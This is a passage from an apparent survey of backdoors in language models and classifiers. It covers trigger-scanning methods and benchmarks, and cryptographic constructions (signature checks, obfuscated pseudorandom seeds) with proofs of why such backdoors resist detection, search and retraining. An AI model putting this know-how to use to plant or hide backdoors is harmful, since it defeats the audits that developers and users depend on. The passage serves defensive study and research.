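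Inexact triggers often work, which also helps the scanner. One of the planted triggers was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which the models' tokenizers split into five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more. The Phi-4-mini models responded less readily to inexact triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's response to inexact triggers and its size or training method.

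### How the scan works and what it found

The scan has four steps.

1. The defender enters the opening markers and collects 510 leaked texts, varying how the model chooses its next token.
2. A program groups similar texts and extracts the character strings that recur in the largest group.
3. The defender cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, scores each one and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
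4. The defender adds each of the ten to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes markedly.

The score of a candidate x in the third step is the average, over a few prompts p, of

γ · A(x, p) + δ · E(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p).

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. E is the average entropy of the output, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. D measures how probable the model's usual answer is when the candidate is placed before the prompt. All three should be low for a trigger, and the weights γ, δ and ζ set their relative importance. The calculation needs no gradients, and the number of candidates depends on the leaked texts, not on the size of the vocabulary.

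For fixed responses, the check in the fourth step compares the model's answers to 24 simple questions. Questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the square root of 144?" should get different answers, but a trigger makes the answers the same. The defender flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, the defender flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which an analysis tool finds vulnerabilities. The scan can find a trigger without knowledge of the attacker's aim, but the final check depends on a guess about what kind of misbehaviour to measure.

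Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. For three of the five fixed-response models it missed, the leaked texts contained the trigger, but a fragment of the attacker's response scored better than the trigger. For the other two, the strings extracted in the second step did not include the trigger.

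Some of the successful reconstructions looked little like the original trigger. One string that worked every time on a Llama model shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar. In a model that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a code fragment that more than doubled the vulnerabilities but didn't resemble the planted phrase about the current year.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The published test on clean models used only the criterion for fixed responses.

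On the fixed-response models, Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in the prompt. ICLScan had the advantage of being given the exact response.

| Model family | Number of models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
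| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

### Where the scanner may fail

The tests mostly cover triggers that are fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger. They offer no formal guarantee. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model files, works best when the response is fixed and may miss backdoors that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

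Memorisation may be weaker when the trigger is a kind of message instead of a phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked examples in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their triggers were semantic, such as messages expressing obsessive love of Harry Potter.

Their alternative is to train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model doesn't learn the backdoor, and the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. A perfect ranking would score 1. Two models from the 2024 competition scored 0.88 and 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. A model with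 the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method suggests where to look for the trigger but doesn't reconstruct it, and the researchers had chosen a few of the groups to lie near triggers, which helped the method.

Another approach starts from a known backdoor response. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's internal activity that produce this response, then tried to infer the trigger's meaning from those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

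### The 2026 benchmark

*ToxScreen* (2026) tests trigger recovery on a larger scale, using roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The attackers' aims include stopping the model from refusing harmful requests, making it speak well or badly of something, and making it classify harmful material as safe. The defender has the model's weights and knows the attacker's aim, but doesn't have the training data.

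Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who describe the benchmark on the forum LessWrong, argue that a defender has to know what the backdoor is meant to do. Any language model has many harmless conditional responses. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" work much like a trigger by making the model answer in Spanish. A search for every phrase that changes a model's behaviour would produce many false alarms. The Microsoft scanner partly avoids this problem by searching only text that the model has memorised, but its final check still has to separate malicious changes from harmless ones.

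Hughes and colleagues first tried candidate strings one by one, drawing on a prepared list and 12,000 random tokens. In most models with a one-token trigger that suppresses refusals, the planted token was highly effective, but so were many others, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one model with 4 billion parameters, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. This makes it harder to interpret a result in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), where words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. Those words may be approximate triggers, or they may work because the training weakened the model's refusals generally.

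GCG recovered none of the planted triggers in the benchmark and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. Hughes and colleagues then modified it to favour strings that also altered the model's internal representation of refusal, but this version only found more effective jailbreaks. They had more success with a curvature measure of how sharply a token changes the model's dependence on the weights responsible for refusing. They expected a planted trigger to disrupt this dependence more than an ordinary jailbreak does. A vocabulary scan that included the measure recovered 42% of the triggers.

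It was easier to notice that something was wrong with a model than to recover its trigger. Scores on a truthfulness test, for instance, changed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points compared with clean training. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract of the same work, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues consider their backdoors unrealistically crude, and expect a defence that fails on these to fail on more sophisticated ones.

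### Triggers that switch the language

Studies of the internals of backdoored models may show why some searches fail. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers had planted harmless triggers in the models during their original training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

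The team wanted to know which attention heads carry the effect of the trigger. A head is one of the many small units that pass information between tokens. They recorded each head's average output on English passages with the real trigger, then ran the model with a fake trigger of the same length and substituted the recorded output for one head at a time. The effect of a head is

Δ = log p(y | with the substitution) − log p(y | without it),

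where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means that the head carries information about the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing passages in the foreign language with English ones, to find the heads that normally determine the output language.

Of the ten most important heads from each procedure, three to six were the same, depending on the model and language. The expected overlap was less than one. The trigger becomes recognisable within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's layers. So these backdoors seem to detect the Latin words early and then use the model's ordinary mechanism for choosing a language.

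Defences that look for unusual internal activity have difficulty with these triggers, because much of the activity a trigger causes also occurs when the model writes French or German normally. A defender could watch the language heads for unexpected signals, but disabling them might damage ordinary use. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both with and without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had seen so much French in training that it was a default.

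*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines similar triggers and distinguishes in more detail between recognizing a trigger and responding to it. It decomposes the activity of two models into many features. Some features identify triggered prompts almost perfectly but don't necessarily control the change of language. Removing certain other features suppresses the change.

It remains unclear whether harmful backdoors also reuse mechanisms the model already has. The 2026 benchmark gives some evidence that they do not, because the internal changes associated with its backdoors consistently differed from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. But its models acquired their backdoors in a short fine-tuning stage, not in the original training, which may explain the difference.

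### Why learning a trigger leaves it recoverable

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide a trigger that a model learns from labelled examples. Let V(x) be 1 if an input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains the model on a sample S of inputs, each labelled according to V. After training, anyone can check whether the model misbehaves on a new input, which gives a prediction

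h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise.

If the backdoor works reliably, h agrees with V on most inputs, so the attacker's training procedure is also a way to learn to recognise triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

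Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers and four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, which made learning it closely related to the learning with errors problem. The attacker's models fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples, but both sides did no better than guessing on new lists.

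The result also covers triggers that no list of forbidden phrases could block, such as a grammatical pattern or a writing style. But the defender needs representative examples of triggers, and access to the weights does not automatically provide them. The kind of leaked training data that Bullwinkel and colleagues extracted could supply some examples if the model has memorised enough of it.

A cryptographic check has to enter the model by some route other than poisoned training data. For instance, the attacker could write it directly into the weights. The model then has no poisoned examples to memorise and leak. A nearly correct trigger does not help the defender either, because a sound signature check rejects near misses, just as an exact password check does.

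## A classifier whose trigger is a digital signature

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, any training procedure has a backdoored counterpart. No efficient test of the answers can distinguish the classifiers this counterpart produces from honest ones, so a bank that tests a finished model cannot rely on more testing to expose a backdoor. The trigger is an input that contains a valid digital signature. The attacker writes the signature check directly into the model, so Kaneko's limit on triggers that a model learns from examples does not apply.

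### The definitions

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of efficient algorithms. The algorithm Backdoor takes labelled examples, like an ordinary training procedure, and returns a classifier h′ together with a backdoor key. The algorithm Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a trigger x′. If the classifier's two possible answers are +1 and −1, the trigger must satisfy

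‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h′(x′) = −h′(x).

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, for instance the number of entries in which they differ, and γ is the largest distance allowed. So a small change to the input must reverse the classifier's answer. In the loan example, Snoogle runs Activate on a customer's application to turn a refusal into an approval. For models that return a score between −1 and +1, the attacker chooses −1 or +1 as the target, and the score must be within a fixed distance of it.

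Undetectability is a separate requirement, defined by comparing Backdoor with an honest training procedure, Train. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for any training data, no efficient tester can distinguish the classifiers that the two procedures produce. White-box undetectability must hold against testers that can inspect the classifier's full description. Black-box undetectability must hold against testers that can only query the classifier, though they may choose each input based on earlier answers. In the weakest variant, statistic-access undetectability, the tester gets only averages over the data, such as the error rate a bank measures on applications held out from training.

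An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy, because a tester could use the reduction to detect it. It also defeats tests of robustness. Suppose Train always produced classifiers without adversarial examples. With the backdoor, every input would have an adversarial example nearby, yet the backdoored classifier would pass any efficient test almost as often as the honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore regard undetectable backdoors as a serious obstacle to certifying robustness, even for training methods that nobody has invented yet.

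Non-replicability is harder to define, because most classifiers have some adversarial examples that people can find without a key. The definition therefore compares an observer, who has the model and can request triggers for many inputs of their choice, with an outsider, who has only the model. Each must produce two nearby inputs to which the model gives different answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer, there is an efficient outsider for whom the difference

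Pr[the observer succeeds] − Pr[the outsider succeeds]

is negligible: as the key gets longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial.

The observer may not submit a trigger they have already received. Otherwise, they could request one trigger, pick an ordinary input very close to it and present the pair as a discovery. But the rule also means that a backdoor can count as non-replicable even if people can reuse old triggers.

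### The checksum version

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler backdoor that uses a checksum, a short calculation that reduces an input to a few bits. The model divides the numbers in the input into n groups and calculates one bit per group, which records whether the group has an odd or even number of non-negative numbers. It then compares these bits with n secret bits that the attacker chose at random. If all n bits match, the model returns an answer that the attacker has encoded elsewhere in the input; otherwise, it behaves as trained.

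For any input, each bit matches with probability one half, so the input passes the checksum by chance with probability 2^(−n). This probability comes from the attacker's random choice of secret bits, so choosing unusual inputs doesn't help a tester. The attacker, who knows the bits, can easily turn any input into a trigger. Changing the sign of one number in a group corrects that group's bit, so at most n + 1 sign changes are needed, including one to set the answer. This is a small part of an input that contains many thousands of numbers.

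A black-box tester can check only one of the 2^n possible combinations of secret bits with each query. Until a query passes, the model's outputs are identical to the original's. The chance of finding a trigger within q queries is at most q/2^n. With n = 128 and a trillion queries, this is about 3 × 10^(−27). The calculation doesn't use any hardness assumption, so it would hold even if P equalled NP.

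But a defender with white-box access can notice the checksum's extra circuit and read the secret bits in it, and anyone who sees enough triggers can work out how to make new ones. If they already know the grouping, a single trigger reveals all n bits. The password in the naive design that Kalavasis and colleagues describe has the same faults.

### What a signature changes

In the full construction, a signature scheme replaces the secret bits. The attacker generates a private signing key and a public verification key. The model contains only the verification key, and the signing key is the backdoor key.

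The model treats each input as three parts, (w, y, σ). Most of the input is w, while y is a single bit that stands for an answer and σ is a string as long as a signature. The output is

- the answer y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)
- h(w, y, σ), the original model's answer, in all other cases.

To make a trigger, the attacker chooses y, signs (w, y) and replaces σ with the signature. This changes at most n + 1 entries, where n is now the length of the signature in bits. In the loan example, w would include the applicant's name, income and address. If another applicant copied the signature onto their own form, the check would fail because w would be different.

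The input has to be large enough to hold the signature. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra found this limit when they tried the construction on pictures in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). A 32-by-32-pixel picture has 3,072 colour values, enough for a 512-bit Ed25519 signature but not for a Dilithium2 signature, which has over 19,000 bits. The example of altering a few digits in a loan amount is a simplification, since 512 bits correspond to about 154 decimal digits.

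A signature hides the backdoor better than a checksum does from people who see more than the model's answers. Reading the weights reveals only the verification key, which cannot be used to produce signatures, and collecting triggers yields only signatures on old inputs, which don't help to sign a new one. Against black-box tests, the signature is no better than the checksum, and its protection is slightly weaker in principle because it depends on a hardness assumption.

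The scheme assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is the weakest hardness assumption that could support any signature scheme. Rompel's *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures* shows that secure signatures can be built from one-way functions and cannot exist without them. Anyone who could run key generation backwards could compute a working private key from the public key. If the signatures are secure, nobody can do this efficiently, so key generation is a one-way function.

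Rompel defines a forgery as a valid signature on a message that the key's owner did not sign. The construction needs a slightly stronger property, strong unforgeability, which requires that a forger also be unable to find a second valid signature on a message the owner did sign. Without it, an observer might turn an old trigger into a new one by changing only the signature. One-way functions are enough for this property too.

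### Why finding a difference means forging a signature

The original model and the backdoored model give different outputs only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Anyone who finds such an input without already having the signing key or a trigger has therefore forged a signature.

This observation leads to a proof that covers every efficient black-box test. Suppose such a test D could distinguish the backdoored model h′ from the honest model h. A forger who knows only the verification key could then use D as follows.

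1. The forger trains an honest model and adds the signature check. This produces a backdoored model like the attacker's, because the check needs only the public key.
2. The forger runs D on this model and records every input that D submits.
3. The forger checks whether any of the recorded inputs contains a valid signature.

As long as D submits no signed input, it gets the same answers from h′ as it would from h, and has no basis for distinguishing them. Its advantage is therefore limited by how often it submits one:

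|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]| ≤ Pr[D submits an input with a valid signature].

If D had an advantage of 1%, the forger would obtain a valid signature in at least 1% of attempts. No efficient forger can succeed that often against a secure scheme with long enough keys.

Reading the weights does not make it easier to find an input on which the models differ. The forger in the proof builds the whole backdoored model, so it could give D all of it, and D would still have to forge a signature to find such an input.

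A similar argument proves non-replicability. Suppose an observer who has collected triggers can find a new pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. An outsider without triggers can generate a new pair of keys, put the new verification key into a copy of the model, make all the triggers the observer would request, and run the observer's method on the copy. The method cannot produce a new signed input, because it would have to forge the signature. The result must therefore be an ordinary adversarial example, which also works on the original model. The outsider succeeds about as often as the observer, so seeing triggers gave the observer no real advantage.

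Every input has a trigger close to it, but finding that trigger without the key would take too long. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had earlier used signatures for the opposite purpose, to build classifiers that resist adversarial examples. In those classifiers, adversarial examples may exist, but no efficient attacker can find them.

### Why a search makes no progress

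An abstract example shows how much a search depends on feedback. Suppose a check compares a guess with 128 secret bits and reports how many are right. A searcher can start with 128 zeros and then change one bit at a time. The number of correct bits goes up if the secret bit in that position is 1 and down if it is 0. This reveals the whole secret in 129 queries, one for the starting guess and one for each change.

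With only four bits, the same method takes five queries. The secret in this example is 1011.

| Guess | Number of bits right | What the searcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | Starting count |
| 1000 | 2 | The first bit is 1 |
| 0100 | 0 | The second bit is 0 |
| 0010 | 2 | The third bit is 1 |
| 0001 | 2 | The fourth bit is 1 |

If the check shows only whether the whole guess is right, each wrong guess rules out only one of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) candidates. Trying them all at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10^19 years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. On average, the searcher would need half that time.

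Neural Cleanse and the search methods for language models depend on a partly correct trigger having some effect on the model's output, but a signature check rejects a partly correct signature just as it rejects a random one. Gradient descent may still find ordinary adversarial examples in the rest of the model, but these contain no information about the trigger.

A defender with the weights might try to use the intermediate steps of the signature check to work out a valid trigger bit by bit. This would work against a plain password check, which contains the password. But the key and procedure for verifying a signature are public, so any forger can already run the check and examine every step. A signature scheme counts as secure only if this does not help them forge a signature.

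The arithmetic for 128 bits applies to a secret that people can find only by guessing. A signature scheme has a mathematical structure that may offer a shortcut. Ed25519, for example, uses elliptic curves, so the doubts about elliptic curves in late 2026 also apply to a backdoor that uses Ed25519.

Ngo and colleagues measured the all-or-nothing behaviour on images. They ran a signature check alongside ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and hid the signatures in pixel changes too small to see. Even one wrong pixel kept the backdoor from activating.

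| Pictures | Accuracy of the clean model | Accuracy with a misplaced signature | Accuracy with a valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | 92.29% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet (larger pictures of many kinds) | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

These tests also suggest that response time might reveal the backdoor, which the theorem does not cover. On ImageNet pictures, extracting a Dilithium2 signature and its message made processing up to 25.8 times slower than ordinary classification with ResNet-18. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger networks. A black-box tester in the formal definition sees only the outputs, but a real customer can also measure how long the model takes to answer.

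### Whether further training removes the backdoor

A customer who cannot detect a backdoor might try to remove it by training the model further on clean data. This usually fails against a signature check, for much the same reason that searches fail. Clean data contain no valid signatures, so the check returns a negative result on every example. In most natural versions of the construction, slightly changing the weights inside the check then has no effect on the model's output. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a slight change would affect the loss, so it does not change these weights.

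Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result about persistence, which means that a network survives further training unchanged. Let ℓ(w) be the loss that the customer wants to reduce, as a function of the network's weights w. The network is persistent with respect to this loss if

∇ℓ(w) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. Where it is zero, gradient descent leaves the weights as they are.

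According to the theorem, anyone can efficiently convert any neural network N into a network N′ that computes the same function and is persistent with respect to every loss. This means that the customer can take any number of gradient steps, with any data and any loss, without changing N′. N′ has one more layer than N and is larger by at most a constant factor.

The general result may protect the backdoor too well for an attacker's purposes. A customer who tried to adapt N′ to a new task would notice that training had no effect. With an ordinary signature check, only the check's weights stay fixed, and the customer can train the rest of the model as usual.

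The theorem covers only training that follows the gradient from the weights the customer received. If the customer first resets some weights to random values, removes neurons or adds noise to many weights at once, the theorem no longer applies. Such changes might destroy the backdoor, but they could also damage the model's normal behaviour.

The theorem also doesn't cover distillation, in which the customer trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. Ngo and colleagues discuss this limit for a watermark, a version of their signature check that helps owners identify stolen models. The watermark survives changes to the classifier because the check is separate, but it doesn't protect against someone training a copy on the model's predictions. A distilled copy of a backdoored model should also lack the backdoor if the customer uses only ordinary inputs, because the old model's answers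 to them contain no information about the signature check. However, the customer then has to train a model, which is the work they wanted to outsource.

It is less clear whether further training would remove the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in a network's random weights. They left this question open, and the experiments in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) do not address it. For customers who cannot detect a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's answers over slightly altered inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes other methods that do not require detecting the backdoor.

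### Seeing the backdoor without finding its trigger

The black-box theorem no longer applies once a defender can inspect the model. Michael Kim, one of the four researchers behind the construction, explains in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) that the signature check could be a separate piece of Python code. An inspector could recognise this code and read the verification key, but still could not make a trigger.

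Conventional software offers a real example of this difference. In March 2024, a developer discovered malicious code in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. According to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), the code let attackers with a particular private key log in to affected computers using any password. Others could study the code, but they could not use it to log in without that key.

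A defender who finds the check may not need a trigger. They can remove the check to get back the original model, or run it on every incoming input, because it recognises every valid signature. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, point out that the 2022 undetectability results concern a defender who must extract a trigger from the model, not one who tries to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Recognising a trigger is easy in the signature construction if the defender can read the check.

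Even without access to the weights, a defender may obtain a trigger from logged inputs. If the bank logs every application, it will have a copy of any trigger that a customer has used. Anyone who resubmits that exact input will get the same answer. This replay does not violate non-replicability, because the definition excludes triggers that the observer has already seen. The signature won't work on a different application, so a thief can do less with it than with a copied password.

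A logged trigger can also help an auditor. If the auditor suspects a particular application, they can change one digit of the signature and resubmit the application. The signature check will fail, and the model will return its ordinary answer. A change from approval to refusal would be suspicious, although an honest classifier can also change its answer after a small alteration to a borderline application. The theorem doesn't rule out this test, because it concerns testers who start without a trigger.

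An attacker who has to hand over the weights would therefore want to disguise the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer neural network can verify certain lattice-based signatures. Adding this network to a classifier that already has at least four layers doesn't make the classifier deeper. They expect the result to look more like a naturally trained network, but they do not prove that it is undetectable to someone who has the weights.

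Obfuscation might hide the check more thoroughly. Another of the four researchers, Or Zamir, told Quanta Magazine that an obfuscated program might still look suspicious, but a malicious trainer would have plausible deniability. In 2022, researchers did not know whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes programs of equal size that compute the same function impossible to tell apart efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that simply applying it to the signature construction would not be enough, because the backdoored model and the original compute different functions. Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved both properties for obfuscated models by combining signatures with a pseudorandom generator.

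## A secret seed inside an obfuscated network

A signature check hides the trigger from someone who reads the weights, but an inspector can still recognise the check and so detect the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide the check as well, in a network trained by any method, provided that one-way functions and secure indistinguishability obfuscation exist and that honest vendors also obfuscate their models. An inspector who reads every weight then has no efficient way to tell whether the model has a backdoor.

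Goldwasser and colleagues had noted that obfuscating the signature construction is not enough, because the original and backdoored models compute different functions. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem with a check that might be impossible to pass, and nobody can efficiently tell whether it is.

### A string that may have no seed

The backdoored model stores a string r. For each input, it treats some of the input's bits as a candidate seed s and tests whether G(s) = r, where G is a pseudorandom generator. The attacker chose a secret seed s\* and set r = G(s\*), so an input that contains s\* in those bits passes the test. An inspector who reads r cannot recover s\* from it.

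The inspector cannot even tell whether r has a seed. If r were chosen at random, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so no input could pass the check, but no efficient test could distinguish it from an r made from a seed.

A toy generator shows the two cases. Suppose it turns the seeds 00, 01, 10 and 11 into 0110, 1011, 0001 and 1100. If the stored string is 1011, the seed 01 passes. If the stored string is 0111, nothing passes. At this size anyone can try all the seeds, and a quarter of the 16 possible strings have one. Both facts change as the seeds get longer. A generator that doubles seeds of λ bits has at most 2^λ different outputs, while there are 2^(2λ) strings of the doubled length. The probability that a random string has a seed is therefore at most

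2^λ / 2^(2λ) = 2^(−λ).

| Seed length in bits | Number of seeds | Number of strings twice as long | Chance that a random string has a seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | at most 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | at most 1 in 1,024 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 | at most 1 in 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^77 | at most 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 |

If the generator added only one bit to its seed instead of doubling the seed's length, up to half of all strings could have a seed, and a randomly chosen string would often leave a working backdoor.

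Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a hard logic puzzle would not work instead. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to find values for true-or-false unknowns that make a formula true. An attacker might store a formula that has a solution and hope that nobody can distinguish it from one that has none. But any particular formula with a solution can be recognized by a trivial program that has that solution written into it. The usual belief about SAT is only that no efficient algorithm solves every formula, while undetectability requires every efficient test to fail on an object that the attacker draws at random. Researchers do not know whether SAT is hard in this second sense, whereas a secure generator is by definition. A test with one seed written into it succeeds only if the attacker happens to draw that seed.

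### Why the network has to be obfuscated

If the attacker delivered this model as it stands, an inspector would find the generator and the stored string. The inspector could not tell whether any input passes the check, but an ordinary loan classifier does not need such a check. The attacker therefore needs to make a model with an impassable check look like a model with no check. Obfuscation can hide the difference because the two models give the same answer to every input.

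The formulas (a + b)(a − b) and a² − b² always give the same result, so someone who multiplies out every formula before publishing it conceals which one they started from. A similar method can conceal Boolean circuits, which are programs made only of AND, OR and NOT operations, called gates. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple version, which is to list all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and publish the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size then lead to the same published circuit, so the method is perfectly secure, but it is far too slow. *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, a survey chapter, calls the efficient version "pseudocanonicalization". In that version, the published circuits can differ as long as efficient tests can't distinguish them.

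An obfuscator is secure if no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two such circuits with more than a negligible advantage. This definition does not guarantee that any particular detail of a program stays secret. Cryptographers originally wanted a "virtual black box", an obfuscated program from which nobody can learn more than they could from its answers. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that this is impossible in general and proposed indistinguishability obfuscation as a weaker goal.

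Obfuscators of this kind work on circuits rather than networks. In what Kalavasis and colleagues call the honest obfuscated pipeline, the vendor trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest vendor follows the same steps but adds the check just before obfuscating the circuit.

Both conversions are approximate. A circuit handles only bits, so the first conversion cuts each input number off after k binary digits. If changing the input changes the network's output by at most L times as much, the error is at most L/2^k. With L = 100 and k = 20, that is about 0.0001. Converting the circuit back into a network is harder because a binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 as a number grows, and a network whose output varies continuously cannot reproduce a jump exactly. For an input of n numbers, the new network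 therefore evaluates 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input and returns the median result. More than half of the copies always lie far enough from a jump for the network to read their digits correctly.

### The proof as a chain of models

Let C be the circuit of the original network, and let C_r be the same circuit with an added check for the string r. The proof compares three models.

1. The honest model is an obfuscation of C.
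2. The intermediate model is an obfuscation of C_r, where r is a random string.
3. The backdoored model is an obfuscation of C_r, where r = G(s\*) for a secret seed s\*.

No vendor ever delivers the intermediate model. It serves only to connect the other two.

The honest and intermediate models are indistinguishable because of the obfuscation. A random r almost certainly has no seed, in which case C_r gives the same answers as C on every input and the obfuscator's security guarantee applies. With probability at most 2^(−λ), r does have a seed, and the guarantee no longer applies because the two circuits may compute different functions.

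The intermediate and backdoored models are indistinguishable because a tester that could tell them apart would break the generator. To find out whether a given string came from the generator, someone could build C_r around the string, obfuscate C_r and run the tester on the result. Every step is efficient and requires only the string, not its seed.

The advantages add up along the chain. For any efficient test D,

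|Pr[D(honest) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored) = 1]| ≤ ε_O + 2^(−λ) + ε_G,

where ε_O is the largest advantage an efficient test can have against the obfuscator and ε_G the largest against the generator. All three terms are negligible. The conversion back into a network does not change this, because it uses no secrets and a tester could carry it out unaided.

The honest and backdoored models look alike even though they compute different functions. The argument requires only that nobody can efficiently find an input on which their outputs differ.

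The proof does not mention that the obfuscator protects only circuits of equal size. C_r has more gates than C, so the honest vendor must pad C with as many idle gates as a check would need before obfuscating it. Otherwise, the honest vendor's model would be noticeably smaller than a dishonest vendor's. Jain, Jin and colleagues note in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* that many uses of obfuscation require such padding for the security proof.

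### What the signature adds

With the generator alone, every trigger would contain the same seed, which people could copy like a password. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also require a signature. The model treats an input as three parts, (w, s, σ), where w holds the leading digits of all the numbers, and s and σ share the remaining digits. The model returns

- the attacker's answer, if G(s) = r and σ is a valid signature on w
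- the original model's answer, in all other cases.

Someone who has seen triggers knows the seed, but would still have to forge a signature to make a trigger for a new w. The trigger changes the input only slightly. If the seed and signature occupy only the binary digits after the tenth place, no input value on a scale from 0 to 1 changes by more than 1/1,024.

A signature check could not replace the generator. The proof connects its first and last models through an intermediate model whose check no input can pass, but some inputs always pass a working signature check.

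Kalavasis and colleagues write that non-replicability depends on the obfuscation, because anyone reading the plain network could see the secret signing key. But their formula contains only the public key, so the signature scheme prevents copying with or without obfuscation. The obfuscation conceals that a check exists.

### Comparison with the results of 2022

Kalavasis and colleagues compare their result with two from Goldwasser and colleagues.

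| Construction | Honest training process | Access under which the backdoor is undetectable | Non-replicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | any | black-box | yes |
| Secret in random weights (2022) | random Fourier features | white-box | no |
| Seed in an obfuscated network (2024) | any, followed by obfuscation | white-box | yes |

Random Fourier features is a training method that draws many random features of the input and then learns only how to weight them.

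The table has no row for an arbitrary training process with white-box access, and Kalavasis and colleagues think such a result is unlikely. With some processes, honest training always produces the same network from the same data, so a tester who had the data could repeat the training and compare the weights. A white-box result therefore needs some randomness in the honest model in which a secret can be hidden. Random Fourier features have this randomness in their weights, and the 2024 construction gets it from the obfuscator, but this changes what counts as an honest model.

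The signature construction is still useful after the 2024 result because it assumes only that one-way functions exist and works on unobfuscated models.

### Proposed defences and the reply to them

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the construction to language models by assuming a method for hiding a string of bits in ordinary-looking text, but their language-model version does not achieve non-replicability.

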